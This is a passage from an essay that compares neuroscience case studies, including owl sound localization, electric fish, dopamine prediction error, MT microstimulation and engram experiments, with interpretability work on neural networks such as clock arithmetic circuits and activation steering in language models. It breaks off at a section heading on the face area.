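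Restricting the mapping also helps, but only partly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)*, a report on a competition to locate variables in language models, repeats Sutter and colleagues' warning and describes an entry with a deliberately weaker nonlinear mapping. But *Parasite Features (2026)* found that even some linear mappings can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one case, a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A researcher who checked only whether the swaps succeeded might have claimed to have discovered the model's grammar.

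*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning (2026)* points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To show that, researchers must also assign each variable its own separate part of the network. A convincing result therefore needs swaps that work on unfamiliar inputs, a mapping that fails on an untrained copy of the network, and, if the claim is about location, a definite place for each variable.

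## Cases in which a theory of the task led to the circuit

Marr and Poggio's first theory of stereo vision described a process too slow for the brain. But researchers have found cells that behave much as other theories of a task require. The best-known cases are how barn owls locate sounds, how electric fish avoid jamming one another's signals, and how dopamine neurons respond to rewards, though researchers later found problems with all three theories.

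### How owls and gerbils locate sounds

A barn owl can catch a mouse in complete darkness by listening for it. To do this, the owl has to work out how far to the left or right the mouse is. One clue is that a sound from the right reaches the right ear first. If the ears are a distance *d* apart and a distant sound comes from an angle θ away from straight ahead, the time difference is roughly

*difference* = *d* sin θ / *c*

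where *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 meters per second. For ears 20 cm apart and a source at 30 degrees, the sound travels an extra 10 cm to the farther ear and arrives 0.29 milliseconds later. A single spike lasts more than three times as long as that. (The formula ignores how sound bends around the head, and a source behind the head at 150 degrees gives the same difference.)

In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure such small differences. It has a row of cells called coincidence detectors, each of which fires only when signals from both ears arrive together. The signals travel along nerve fibers that act as delay lines. The fibers from each ear enter the row from opposite ends, so cells that receive the right ear's signal early receive the left ear's signal late. When a sound comes from 30 degrees to the right, the right ear's signal has a head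 start of 0.29 milliseconds. The two signals then coincide at the cell that the right ear's signal takes 0.29 milliseconds longer to reach than the left ear's. A sound from straight ahead activates the middle cell. The position of the most active cell therefore indicates the direction of the sound.

Jeffress had no evidence that any brain contained such a circuit. In 1988 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found one in the barn owl's brainstem. Fibers carrying signals from the two ears enter a cluster of cells from opposite sides, and each signal's delay grows steadily as it crosses the cluster. Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone could have explained this circuit so well without the theory, just by recording from cells and staining tissue. Nobody can test that claim, but Jeffress's proposal gave physiologists something definite to measure.

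Mammals face the same problem, but gerbils appear to solve it with a different algorithm. Many of their cells respond best to time differences longer than a gerbil's small head can produce, so the most active cell can't indicate the sound's direction. On a leading account, the gerbil's brain instead compares the activity of two large groups of cells, one on each side. A sound from one side activates the opposite group more, and a sound from straight ahead activates both equally.

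### Multiple realizability

Philosophers introduced the idea of multiple realizability in the 1960s to argue that a mental state such as pain need not be the same physical state in every species. The owl and the gerbil differ in their algorithms as well as their circuits. Even within one species, the same algorithm can work with different circuit settings. Modelers of a crab's stomach circuit have found many settings that produce nearly the same rhythm.

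Jeffress correctly identified the task for both animals, which use the time difference between the ears, but only the owl uses the algorithm he proposed. A good theory of a task can therefore narrow the search for a circuit without establishing what the circuit does. Researchers still have to examine the circuit in each species and in each artificial network.

The owl's algorithm and the gerbil's should also fail in different ways. If an experimenter silenced a few neighboring cells, an owl that relies on a row of detectors should misjudge sounds from one direction, while an animal that compares two large groups of cells should locate sounds almost as well as before.

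### How electric fish avoid jamming

Some fish produce a weak electric field that oscillates a few hundred times a second, and they find objects in the dark by sensing how the objects distort it. Two fish with nearly the same frequency interfere with each other, so each shifts its frequency away from the other's. Biologists call this the jamming avoidance response.

In 1963 Akira Watanabe and Kimihisa Takeda picked up a fish's electric field in a small tank, shifted its frequency slightly, and played it back to the fish. The fish reliably changed the frequency of its own field. This suited physiologists well, because they could control the stimulus precisely and measure the response in the fish's field.

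The fish's problem is harder than it looks. Suppose a fish at 400 cycles per second meets a neighbor at 404. The combined signal grows stronger and weaker four times a second. A neighbor at 396 produces the same four beats, but the fish should lower its frequency in the first case and raise it in the second. Walter Heiligenberg and his coworkers showed that the fish can tell the two apart by combining the signal's strength with its timing. If the neighbor's signal is fairly weak, these change roughly as follows:

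*strength* ≈ 1 + *m* cos(2π*Dt*)

*timing* ≈ *m* sin(2π*Dt*)

Here *m* is the relative strength of the neighbor's signal, *D* is the neighbor's frequency minus the fish's own, and *t* is time. While the signal is weakening, the waves run slightly ahead of the fish's own rhythm if the neighbor is at 404, and slightly behind if it is at 396. The fish has no outside clock to judge this by, so it compares the timing at parts of its skin where the neighbor's signal is stronger with the timing at parts where it is weaker.

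Heiligenberg then traced the computation through the brain. Some receptors in the skin respond to the strength of the signal and others to its timing. Cells in the midbrain combine the two, and later cells respond differently to neighbors with higher and lower frequencies. Their signals reach the pacemaker, the cluster of cells that sets the fish's own frequency. Krakauer and colleagues call this perhaps the most complete account of any vertebrate circuit from sensory input to motor output.

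The success with jamming avoidance got physiologists used to applying electrical distortions to the whole fish at once. Fish treat these as signals from other fish, whereas prey distort the field only over a small patch of skin. Researchers did not fully appreciate the difference until they tracked fish catching prey in three dimensions and calculated the signals the brain would have received. When they applied small, local distortions in the laboratory, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that handles them differently from whole-body distortions. The earlier account of jamming avoidance was still correct, but it was a poor guide to how the same fish hunts.

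*Beyond the Jamming Avoidance Response* examined groups of three or more fish. If a fish signaling at 400 cycles per second has neighbors at 420 and 383, it receives beats at 20 and 17 per second, and the strength of the beating rises and falls three times a second. The fish respond to this slower rhythm, which a steady signal from one artificial neighbor cannot produce.

### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

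The theory behind the third case came from experiments on how animals learn. If food repeatedly follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when it sees the light. If the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light and still gives the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. It suggests that animals learn from surprise, because the rat already expected food from the light and so wasn't surprised when food followed the light and sound together.

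In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this idea into an algorithm, temporal difference (TD) learning. The learner estimates a value *V* at every moment, which is the total reward it expects from then on. It does not have to wait for the reward to find out whether an estimate was wrong, because each estimate should agree with the next one. Any disagreement is the prediction error:

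δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*)

Here *r* is the reward at that moment, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a cue appears without warning and a reward of 1 follows shortly afterwards. We set γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. Before learning, every value is 0. After learning, the value is 1 from the cue until the reward and 0 otherwise.

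| | Error when the cue appears | Error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|
| **Before learning** | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| **After learning** | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| **After learning, reward omitted** | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Recordings from monkeys closely match this table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes midbrain neurons that release dopamine. The monkeys learned to touch a lever when a light came on, and received a drop of juice. At first, most of the neurons fired briefly after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Nothing else happened at that moment, so the neurons must have had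 access to a prediction of when the juice would come.

Schultz's group had already recorded from these cells when Montague (1996) and two coauthors applied the theory to the data, so the theory did not lead anyone to the cells, although people often tell the story that way. The theory did offer an account of what the cells might be computing, and it made new predictions. For example, if one light predicts a second light and the second predicts juice, the neurons should respond only to the first light. If the second light then fails to appear, their firing should drop when it was due.

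Schultz and colleagues also pointed out that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of the time since a cue, which it has to do to predict when a reward will come. They simply assumed a separate signal for each moment after the cue. Much of the later dispute is about assumptions of this kind.

### The challenge from looking backward

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals mainly learn by looking back. When a reward arrives, the animal checks which cues came before it. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), stores how often a cue precedes a reward, and then works out how often a reward follows the cue:

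*P*(reward follows cue) = *P*(cue precedes reward) × *P*(reward) / *P*(cue)

If a cue appears 100 times and there are only ten rewards, each preceded by the cue, the backward probability is 1, but the forward probability is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. On this theory, dopamine signals that an event is worth finding a cause for, not that a prediction was wrong.

Supporters of TD learning replied that Jeong's group had tested only simple versions of it. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay by one of those supporters, describes a virtual-reality experiment that suddenly moved mice closer to a reward or farther away. Dopamine briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back, as it should if it tracks moment-to-moment changes in value. The essay argues that ANCCR does not reproduce this.

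Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed a test to distinguish between the theories. Mice learned that an odor led to water 75% of the time. The researchers then gave one group extra water without warning and another group the same extra water after a new odor. In both groups, the original odor now preceded only half of the rewards instead of all of them, so a simple backward-looking theory predicts the same loss of interest in both. But the mice licked less in response to the original odor only when the extra water came without warning. The dopamine response to that odor also fell much more in that group.

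TD learning can explain this if the time between trials has a value of its own. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so the odor is less of an improvement. If the odor's value is 0.75 and the value of waiting rises from 0 to 0.4, the error at the odor falls from 0.75 to 0.35. However, the 1997 version of TD learning predicts no change in either group, and a version with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues had to find the right description of how a mouse divides up the time. Their description is more plausible because artificial networks trained by TD learning developed a similar one without being given it.

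Jeong's side has also found results that TD learning has trouble explaining. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained mice to expect sugar water after a tone. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials to learn, and mice that waited ten minutes needed about nine. Both groups took almost the same total time, so nine out of ten trials had apparently taught the first group nothing extra. ANCCR predicts this, because each reward should count for more when rewards are rare. In TD learning, the modeler normally just chooses the amount learned per trial. ANCCR's predicted scaling did fail at the longest interval, an hour, where mice needed 3.6 trials instead of 1.3.

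Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, then tested how mice unlearn. Two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. Some mice heard only tone A, without reward, until they stopped responding to it. When the rewards returned, these mice relearned the tone within a few trials, so the memory had survived. Other mice had the same sessions, then heard only tone B, with its usual rewards. They relearned tone A slowly. A theory in which mice learn by looking back from each reward predicts this, because tone A did not precede any of the rewards in the tone B sessions. In a related experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons at the time of those rewards protected the memory of tone A.

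They also answered Qian and colleagues by suggesting that the mice treated the two odors as partly the same, so that water after the new odor still counted in favor of the old one. This may be right, but it is an extra assumption, much like the value of waiting in the rival account. Each theory needs such an assumption to explain the other side's best experiment.

The search for a circuit that implements TD learning has made progress. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes experiments by Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard. When the team stimulated one type of cell in the striatum, a deep brain region that receives much of the dopamine, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then, after a delay, were inhibited. If the striatal cells carry the current value, the burst acts as the new value and the inhibition subtracts the slightly older one, which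 gives *V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*). The same pattern appeared in untrained mice. Vijay Namboodiri, who helped develop ANCCR, replied that his model also involves a difference between successive values, so the finding does not rule it out.

Others doubt that these signals are mainly about learning. *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* (Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) measured the small movements that mice make while held in place, and argued that dopamine regulates how they act. By contrast, *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025) discusses an experiment in which dopamine drove learning by creating a prediction error, and not just by making the reward seem more valuable.

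There is strong evidence that many dopamine neurons signal something close to a change in expected reward. It is much less certain how the brain uses that signal, and whether TD learning correctly describes what the brain learns. After nearly 30 years, the table above still describes the original recordings well, but several theories can now predict a similar pattern.

### Two ways to add on a clock

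Artificial networks offer a cleaner example of multiple realizability. Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. They noticed that its internal representations of the numbers rose and fell in regular waves, and worked out that it was using trigonometry to add.

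The network places each number at an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. Adding the angles gives 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. A network can't simply add angles, because it represents each number by its coordinates on the circle, which are a cosine and a sine. But it can combine these by multiplying them:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

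A similar formula gives the sine. The network used several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order around each, and chose the answer that fit best across all of them. To check this, Nanda's team removed waves from the network's activity. The network failed without the waves that belonged to these circles, but removing the others did no harm.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that networks with a slightly different design solved the same task in another way. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza. A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 8 and 7, this point lies at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Both points are on the same line through the center, and so are the midpoints of other pairs that add up to 3. Each answer has its own line, like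 a pair of opposite pizza slices, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the center, which lies on every line. The network avoids this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. But its confidence still depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while a Clock network's confidence hardly does. Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, so we can't tell them apart by their accuracy, but we can by the scores they give to their answers.

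### Whether these were just easy cases

The tasks in all these cases are unusually narrow. The owl has to find one angle, the fish has to tell whether its neighbor's frequency is higher or lower than its own, and the network outputs one of 113 numbers. The prediction error is also a single quantity. Researchers could write down the correct answer for any input and check a cell or a unit against it, which nobody can do for recognizing a friend or writing a good paragraph.

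Pillow's explanation, that theory first works only on easy problems, is therefore quite plausible. The animals were also specialists. Barn owls hunt by sound in the dark and electric fish depend on their electric sense, so physiologists had good reason to expect large, orderly circuits for these tasks. Work on gerbils suggests that a specialist's circuit may be a poor guide to those of other species.

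Marr's theory of lightness and the first Marr and Poggio theory of stereo vision also began with clearly defined problems, but neither turned out to describe how the brain solves them. Textbooks seldom list such failures next to Jeffress's success, so nobody knows how often a good theory of a narrow task leads to the right circuit. Finding out would require a list of such theories that were proposed before anyone had looked for the cells.

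Selection also can't explain why Jeffress got so much right. He proposed both delay lines and coincidence detectors, in a particular arrangement, 40 years before Carr and Konishi's study, and he is unlikely to have guessed something that specific by luck.

The order of events varied more than the usual accounts suggest. The owl is the only case in which theory clearly came before the discovery of the cells. In the fish, experiments on behavior came first. Schultz had recorded from dopamine neurons before anyone explained their activity with TD learning, and Nanda's team found the trigonometry by looking inside the network. In every case, it helped that researchers had an exact description of the task by the time they had to make sense of the parts.

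## Recording and stimulating cells while an animal decides or remembers

An exact description of a task also lets researchers measure a cell and an animal on the same scale. In the late 1980s William Newsome, Anthony Movshon, Kenneth Britten and their colleagues did this with monkeys that judged which way a patch of dots was moving. They could compare the weakest motion one neuron reliably signaled with the weakest motion the monkey reliably saw. They could also express the effect of an electric current in the brain as a percentage of extra moving dots.

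### The moving-dot task

The monkey fixes its gaze on a point while dots appear to one side for a second or two. Some dots move together in one direction, and the rest jump about at random. The monkey then looks at one of two lights to report the direction, and gets a drop of water or juice if it is right. The experimenters control the difficulty by changing the percentage of dots that move together, called the coherence. At 0% coherence there is no right answer, so they reward the monkey on a random half of the trials.

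A psychometric curve plots the monkey's accuracy against the strength of the stimulus. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, described it with the formula

*p* = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(*c*/α)ᵝ]

Here *p* is the share of correct answers, *c* is the coherence, and β sets how steeply the curve climbs. At zero coherence, *p* is 0.5, as expected from guessing. The threshold α is the coherence at which the monkey answers correctly about 82% of the time.

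The team recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), a visual region where more than 90% of the cells prefer one direction of motion. They already had evidence that damaging MT impaired motion perception. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) report that destroying two or three square millimeters of MT raised a monkey's motion thresholds three- to eightfold in the half of its visual field opposite the damage. Its thresholds in the other half did not change, and neither did its ability to judge the orientation of stationary stripes. With daily practice the monkey recovered within a week. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, recovered only partly.

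### From spikes to percent correct

The researchers needed a rule for converting a neuron's spikes into a choice of direction. They imagined an observer who sees only the spike counts of two cells, the recorded neuron and an "antineuron" that is identical except that it prefers the opposite direction. The observer chooses the direction preferred by whichever cell fires more. Since the antineuron is imaginary, its counts come from the recorded neuron's responses to motion in the opposite direction.

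Suppose that at some coherence the neuron fires 9, 14 and 20 spikes on three trials with motion in its preferred direction, and 6, 10 and 15 spikes on three trials with the opposite motion. There are nine ways to pair these counts:

| | Opposite: 6 | Opposite: 10 | Opposite: 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferred: 9** | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Preferred: 14** | right | right | wrong |
| **Preferred: 20** | right | right | right |

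The observer is right in six of nine cases, or 67%. If stronger motion separates the counts further, to 14, 20 and 25 against 4, 8 and 15, the observer is right in eight of nine, or 89%. Repeating this at every coherence gives the neurometric curve, which has a threshold, as the monkey's curve does. For one real neuron, the method gave 51% correct at 0.8% coherence and 99% at 12.8%. The neuron's threshold was 4.4%, and the monkey's on the same trials was 6.1%.

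That neuron was fairly typical. Across 216 neurons, the neuronal threshold averaged 1.19 times the monkey's, and in about half the cases the two curves did not differ significantly. Some neurons had much lower thresholds than the monkey. In one session, the neuron's threshold was 4.7% and the monkey's was 13%.

If the monkey could average 100 equally good neurons with independent noise, the noise would shrink tenfold, and the monkey should see much weaker motion than any single cell could signal. The monkey did not perform that well, so Britten and colleagues concluded that it uses either a few independent signals or a larger pool of cells whose noise is partly shared.

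The match also holds mainly on average. Across sessions, neuronal and behavioral thresholds were only weakly correlated (0.29), and most of that correlation came from differences between monkeys. The researchers had also adjusted the size, position, speed and direction of the dots to suit each neuron. *A neural correlate of perceptual segmentation in macaque middle temporal cortical area* reports that in a different motion task, the neurons' thresholds averaged 12 times one monkey's threshold and 16 times the other's. So a single MT cell can be about as sensitive as the whole animal, but only on a task that suits the cell.

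### Choice probability

Similar thresholds don't show that the monkey uses the cell, so the team looked at trials with the same stimulus on which the monkey gave different answers. They repeated the calculation in the table, but sorted the spike counts by the monkey's choice instead of by the motion. The result is the cell's choice probability, the chance that the cell fired more on a random trial when the monkey picked the cell's preferred direction than on a random trial when it picked the other direction. A value of 0.5 means no relationship, and 1 means the cell's firing always separates the two choices.

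In *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, Britten, Newsome and colleagues found an average choice probability of about 0.55 across 299 cells, where 0.5 is chance. On average, a cell fired about 7% more when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction. This relationship held when the monkey saw exactly the same dots every time, so chance variation in the display did not cause it. It disappeared when the dots were outside the cell's receptive field. It appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the cell's response and stayed constant, which they took as a sign that the cells influence the decision and not the other way around.

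Other explanations are possible. A cell that contributes nothing to the decision will still have a choice probability above 0.5 if its noise is correlated with the noise of cells that do contribute. The decision, or an expectation about it, may also feed back to sensory areas. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises this possibility for two other motion areas.

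In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these possibilities by silencing cells in MT and another visual area, V4. They measured local field potentials, the combined voltage changes of many cells and their inputs, which persist when the local cells stop spiking. Silencing reduced the choice probability of fast fluctuations (70 to 150 cycles a second) from 0.521 to chance. The choice probability of slower fluctuations (30 to 70 cycles a second) went from 0.526 to 0.521, a difference well within the noise.

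The slower signal is more informative because it still predicted choices when the local cells could not influence anything. At least part of its correlation with choices must therefore come from elsewhere. The loss of the fast signal is consistent with a causal role, but fast fluctuations closely follow local spiking, so they might have lost their link to choices even without one.

### Adding motion with a current

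Daniel Salzman, Britten and Newsome ran the most direct test in 1990. Neighboring cells in MT respond most to similar directions of motion, so a weak current can excite a small group of cells tuned to upward motion, for example. They applied a current of 10 microamperes on a random half of the trials, while the dots were visible.

If the monkey relies on these cells, the current should make it choose their preferred direction more often, and it did. In one experiment, the current shifted the monkey's whole psychometric curve by 7.7 percentage points of coherence, the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the cells' preferred direction. In another, the shift was 20.1 points. Newsome and colleagues report that stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and that it biased choices toward the preferred direction at 29 of those 30.

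Three results make this evidence more convincing than the twitches Fritsch and Hitzig produced in dogs. Stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimeter apart, where the cells preferred opposite directions, biased the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots were outside the stimulated cells' receptive field. The current was probably not just triggering a particular eye movement, because the preferred direction and the eye movement used to report it varied from site to site.

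The team had now damaged, recorded from and stimulated MT during the same task, and the results all agreed. They still cautioned that much of motion perception might not depend on it.

Predicting the effects of stimulation is harder for more complex images. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) used a computer model to choose how to stimulate a monkey's visual cortex. The monkey's choices shifted significantly in the intended direction, but the model's predictions for individual sites and images had a correlation of only 0.09 with the actual effects.

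### A strong correlation that seemed not to matter

Researchers next looked for where the brain turns motion signals into a decision. The leading candidate was the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose cells help control eye movements. While a monkey watches the dots, the firing rate of many LIP cells gradually rises or falls, and it changes faster when the motion is stronger, as if the cells were adding up the evidence.

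In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas and then silenced each with the drug muscimol. (One of them was Jonathan Pillow, the critic of Marr's levels.)

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| **Average choice probability** | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| **Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing** | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

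The monkeys could apparently do without the area that had the stronger link to decisions. The drug was clearly working, because electrodes showed that the cells had stopped firing, and the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often when they were free to look at either of two targets.

Katz and colleagues checked whether another part of the brain had taken over, and found no clear sign that it had. If the monkeys had been gradually adapting, their performance should have changed within or across sessions, but it did not. The researchers also placed both targets on the affected side, to make the LIP of the other hemisphere less useful, and the inactivation still had no clear effect.

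In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022), Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues reached a different result by silencing about one and a half times as much tissue and looking at the earliest trials. In the first hundred trials, all four monkeys were biased against the target on the affected side. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was nearly gone after 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions. The silenced cells had not recovered, and two monkeys tested at the end of a session still preferred treats on the unaffected side. The researchers suspect that the earlier experiments left enough LIP cells working for the monkeys to compensate sooner.

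This is good evidence that LIP can affect such decisions, but weaker support for the idea that it adds up the evidence for them. The main effect was a bias toward one side, and the effect on sensitivity was inconsistent. The monkeys in the earlier study had shown a similar bias when there was no motion to judge, so some of the new effect could be a general neglect of one side of space. Jeurissen and colleagues answer that they would expect a bias, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both choices.

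The role of LIP also seems to depend on the task. Katz's group had pointed out that nobody had silenced the part of LIP that responds to the location of the moving dots, rather than the location of a target. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* describes later work by David Freedman and colleagues, who trained monkeys to sort directions of motion into categories. Silencing LIP in those monkeys showed that it helps to evaluate the stimulus itself. In rats, silencing a similar parietal region did not impair decisions about accumulated evidence.

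A choice probability of 0.70 is weak evidence about what a part of a network does, because it may reflect a decision made elsewhere. Silencing the part without changing behavior is also weak evidence, because the network may have recovered quickly.

### Reactivating a memory

Lashley looked for the engram, the physical trace of a memory, by cutting out brain tissue. Modern researchers label the cells that are active while an animal learns, then switch those cells on or off.

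Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues at MIT reported the best-known experiment in 2012. They altered mice so that active cells in part of the hippocampus would make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food blocked this labeling, so the researchers could choose when it happened by withdrawing the drug. They shocked the mice in one chamber while the cells were being labeled. Later, in a different chamber where the mice had never been shocked, the researchers shone light on the labeled cells and the mice froze, a sign of fear. Light did not make mice freeze if the cells had been labeled in a chamber where the mice were not shocked, even if the mice had since been shocked elsewhere.

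A year later the group created a false memory. They labeled the cells that were active in a harmless chamber, then reactivated them with light while shocking the mice in a second chamber. The mice later froze in the first chamber, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third. Other teams silenced labeled cells and found that mice froze less where they had been shocked, so there is evidence that such cells are necessary for recall as well as sufficient.

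In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues trained mice and then gave them a drug that blocks the making of new proteins. The mice froze much less when they returned to the chamber, as if they had forgotten the shocks. But light on the labeled cells still made them freeze, even though those cells lacked the strengthened connections that most neuroscientists expect a lasting memory to need. The memory had apparently survived in some form that returning to the chamber could no longer bring back.

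These experiments show that a small set of cells is linked to a particular place, and that activating those cells with light can bring back the fear associated with it. They don't show how the cells represent the place. The light also makes the labeled cells fire together in a pattern that the brain would not normally produce. And unlike the motion studies, these experiments don't measure the effects of light and natural reminders on one scale, so when a mouse freezes, the experimenter can't tell whether the light was equivalent to a glimpse of the chamber or a full minute inside it.

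People disagree about how much these experiments explain. Philosophers such as John Bickle hold that the way to explain behavior is to intervene on cells and molecules. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) defend the experiments but reject that conclusion. They point out that researchers knew where to aim their light only because of earlier work in psychology and on the hippocampus as a whole. A cell can also belong to several groups, so a list of labeled cells may not identify a single memory.

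They propose that an engram is a causal pattern that different cells could carry, not a fixed physical thing. That would explain how a memory can outlast changes in its cells. It also makes the theory harder to test, unless its supporters specify the pattern well enough to recognize it in new cells. Parker gives a reason for caution about cellular explanations too. A review of research on the strengthening of hippocampal connections said there was still no definitive proof that this strengthening underlies learning, but that few neuroscientists doubted such proof would come.

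### Steering language models

The counterpart of microstimulation in a language model is steering, in which researchers add a vector to a layer's activations while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *kv*

*h* is the normal activity, *v* is the steering vector and *k* is its strength. A simple way to find *v* is to take the average activity on texts with some property and subtract the average on texts without it. If a two-unit layer averages (3, 1) on polite replies and (1, 2) on rude ones, *v* is (2, −1). Adding it should make the model's replies more polite. Researchers can also train the vector directly or use a direction from a sparse autoencoder.

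If the replies do become more polite, activity along that direction can influence politeness, but the model may not normally control politeness this way. A large *k* can push the activity far outside its usual range, much as light can force cells to fire in an unnatural pattern. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. Steering can show that a component affects the output, but the same change may be consistent with several accounts of what the component does.

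Where researchers collect the vector also matters. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only this choice, across three models and four kinds of task, and found large differences in success. The best vectors came from points where the model was about to produce the behavior, rather than points where the behavior merely appeared in the text. A vector for politeness may therefore be closer to a plan to be polite than to a recognition of politeness. Salzman's team had to rule out the same kind of confusion by checking that their current was not simply triggering eye movements.

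Steering has mostly been worse than prompting at controlling models. On AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, prompting beat every steering method tested, and directions from sparse autoencoders did poorly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found prompting better overall. Averaged over three models, prompts scored around 3.0, while the best steering method scored between 2.25 and 2.43, depending on what it had to control. Steering could match or beat prompting only when the instruction was very general.

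Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, give a plausible explanation for part of the gap. They treated a prompt as a steering method and measured how it changed the activity at each token. The prompt changed the activity a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and popular steering methods don't reproduce this variation. Heyman and Vandeputte then trained small models to imitate a prompt by setting the steering strength separately for each token. These models beat existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on tests of adopting a persona.

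A direction may still represent what researchers claim it does even if steering along it works less well than a prompt, since Salzman's current was also a crude substitute for real dots. But comparing steering with prompting is a good test of the claim. If a prompt makes a model polite without changing the activity along the supposed politeness direction, the model must have another way of being polite.

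### Matching a model's activity to its choices

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the closest equivalent of the motion studies in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models that accept images simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had more contrast, and varied the difficulty in small steps. The models produced orderly psychometric curves. Qwen 2.5 7B had a strong bias in a task about the size of circles, much like a monkey that favors one side.

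For each image, the researchers also recorded the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. They wanted to know whether it behaves like the noisy internal evidence that neuroscientists believe animals use. But a model's scores are identical every time it processes the same image, and randomly sampling the answer adds noise only after the scores are computed. To make the scores vary, the researchers created many images of equal difficulty that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of the objects.

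At any given difficulty, answers with a larger logit difference were more likely to be correct. As the images became easier, the difference grew when the model was right and shrank when it was wrong. Noisy evidence should produce this pattern, because when the model gets an easy image wrong, the evidence usually favors the wrong answer only slightly. The full pattern did not appear in harder visual reasoning tasks.

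This is a trial-by-trial comparison, but the logit difference is the last step before the answer. If the model always gives the answer with the higher logit, the choice probability of the logit difference is 1 by definition. The equivalent of an MT cell would be a unit or direction much earlier in the network, where a link to the choice is not guaranteed.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) related internal activity to the choice a model made in each of 541 responses in strategic games. One model's first recordings could not be compared because they came from different points in the text for different kinds of answer, so the researchers recorded again at a uniform point. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, compared whole models instead of single trials. The measurement method produced some of the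 steepness of the internal slopes. After the researchers corrected for this, models with steeper internal slopes also tended to have steeper slopes in the answers they gave as different personas, with a correlation of 0.88. The researchers did not show that the internal directions cause the answers.

None of the three repeated all the steps of the motion studies. To do so, researchers would compute a neurometric curve for an inner direction, relate variation in activity along that direction to the model's choices on equally difficult images, and then steer along it to measure how much extra contrast would have the same effect. They could do this on the visual tasks that Kumaran's team has already built, and then remove the direction to check whether the model's choices depend on it.

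## Evidence from brain imaging and decoding

Electrodes reach only a few cells at a time, and surgeons implant them in people only for medical reasons. In the 1990s, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) let researchers observe the whole brain of a healthy volunteer during a task. It also revived the dispute over localization, because researchers no longer had to wait for an injury to study what a region does.

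An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen, not spikes. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels bring more oxygen than the neurons use, and the signal from that region rises over several seconds. The scanner gives one value for each voxel, a block of tissue typically about three millimeters wide. A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, so one that responds to both faces and shoes may contain some neurons that respond to faces and others that respond to shoes.

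### The face area

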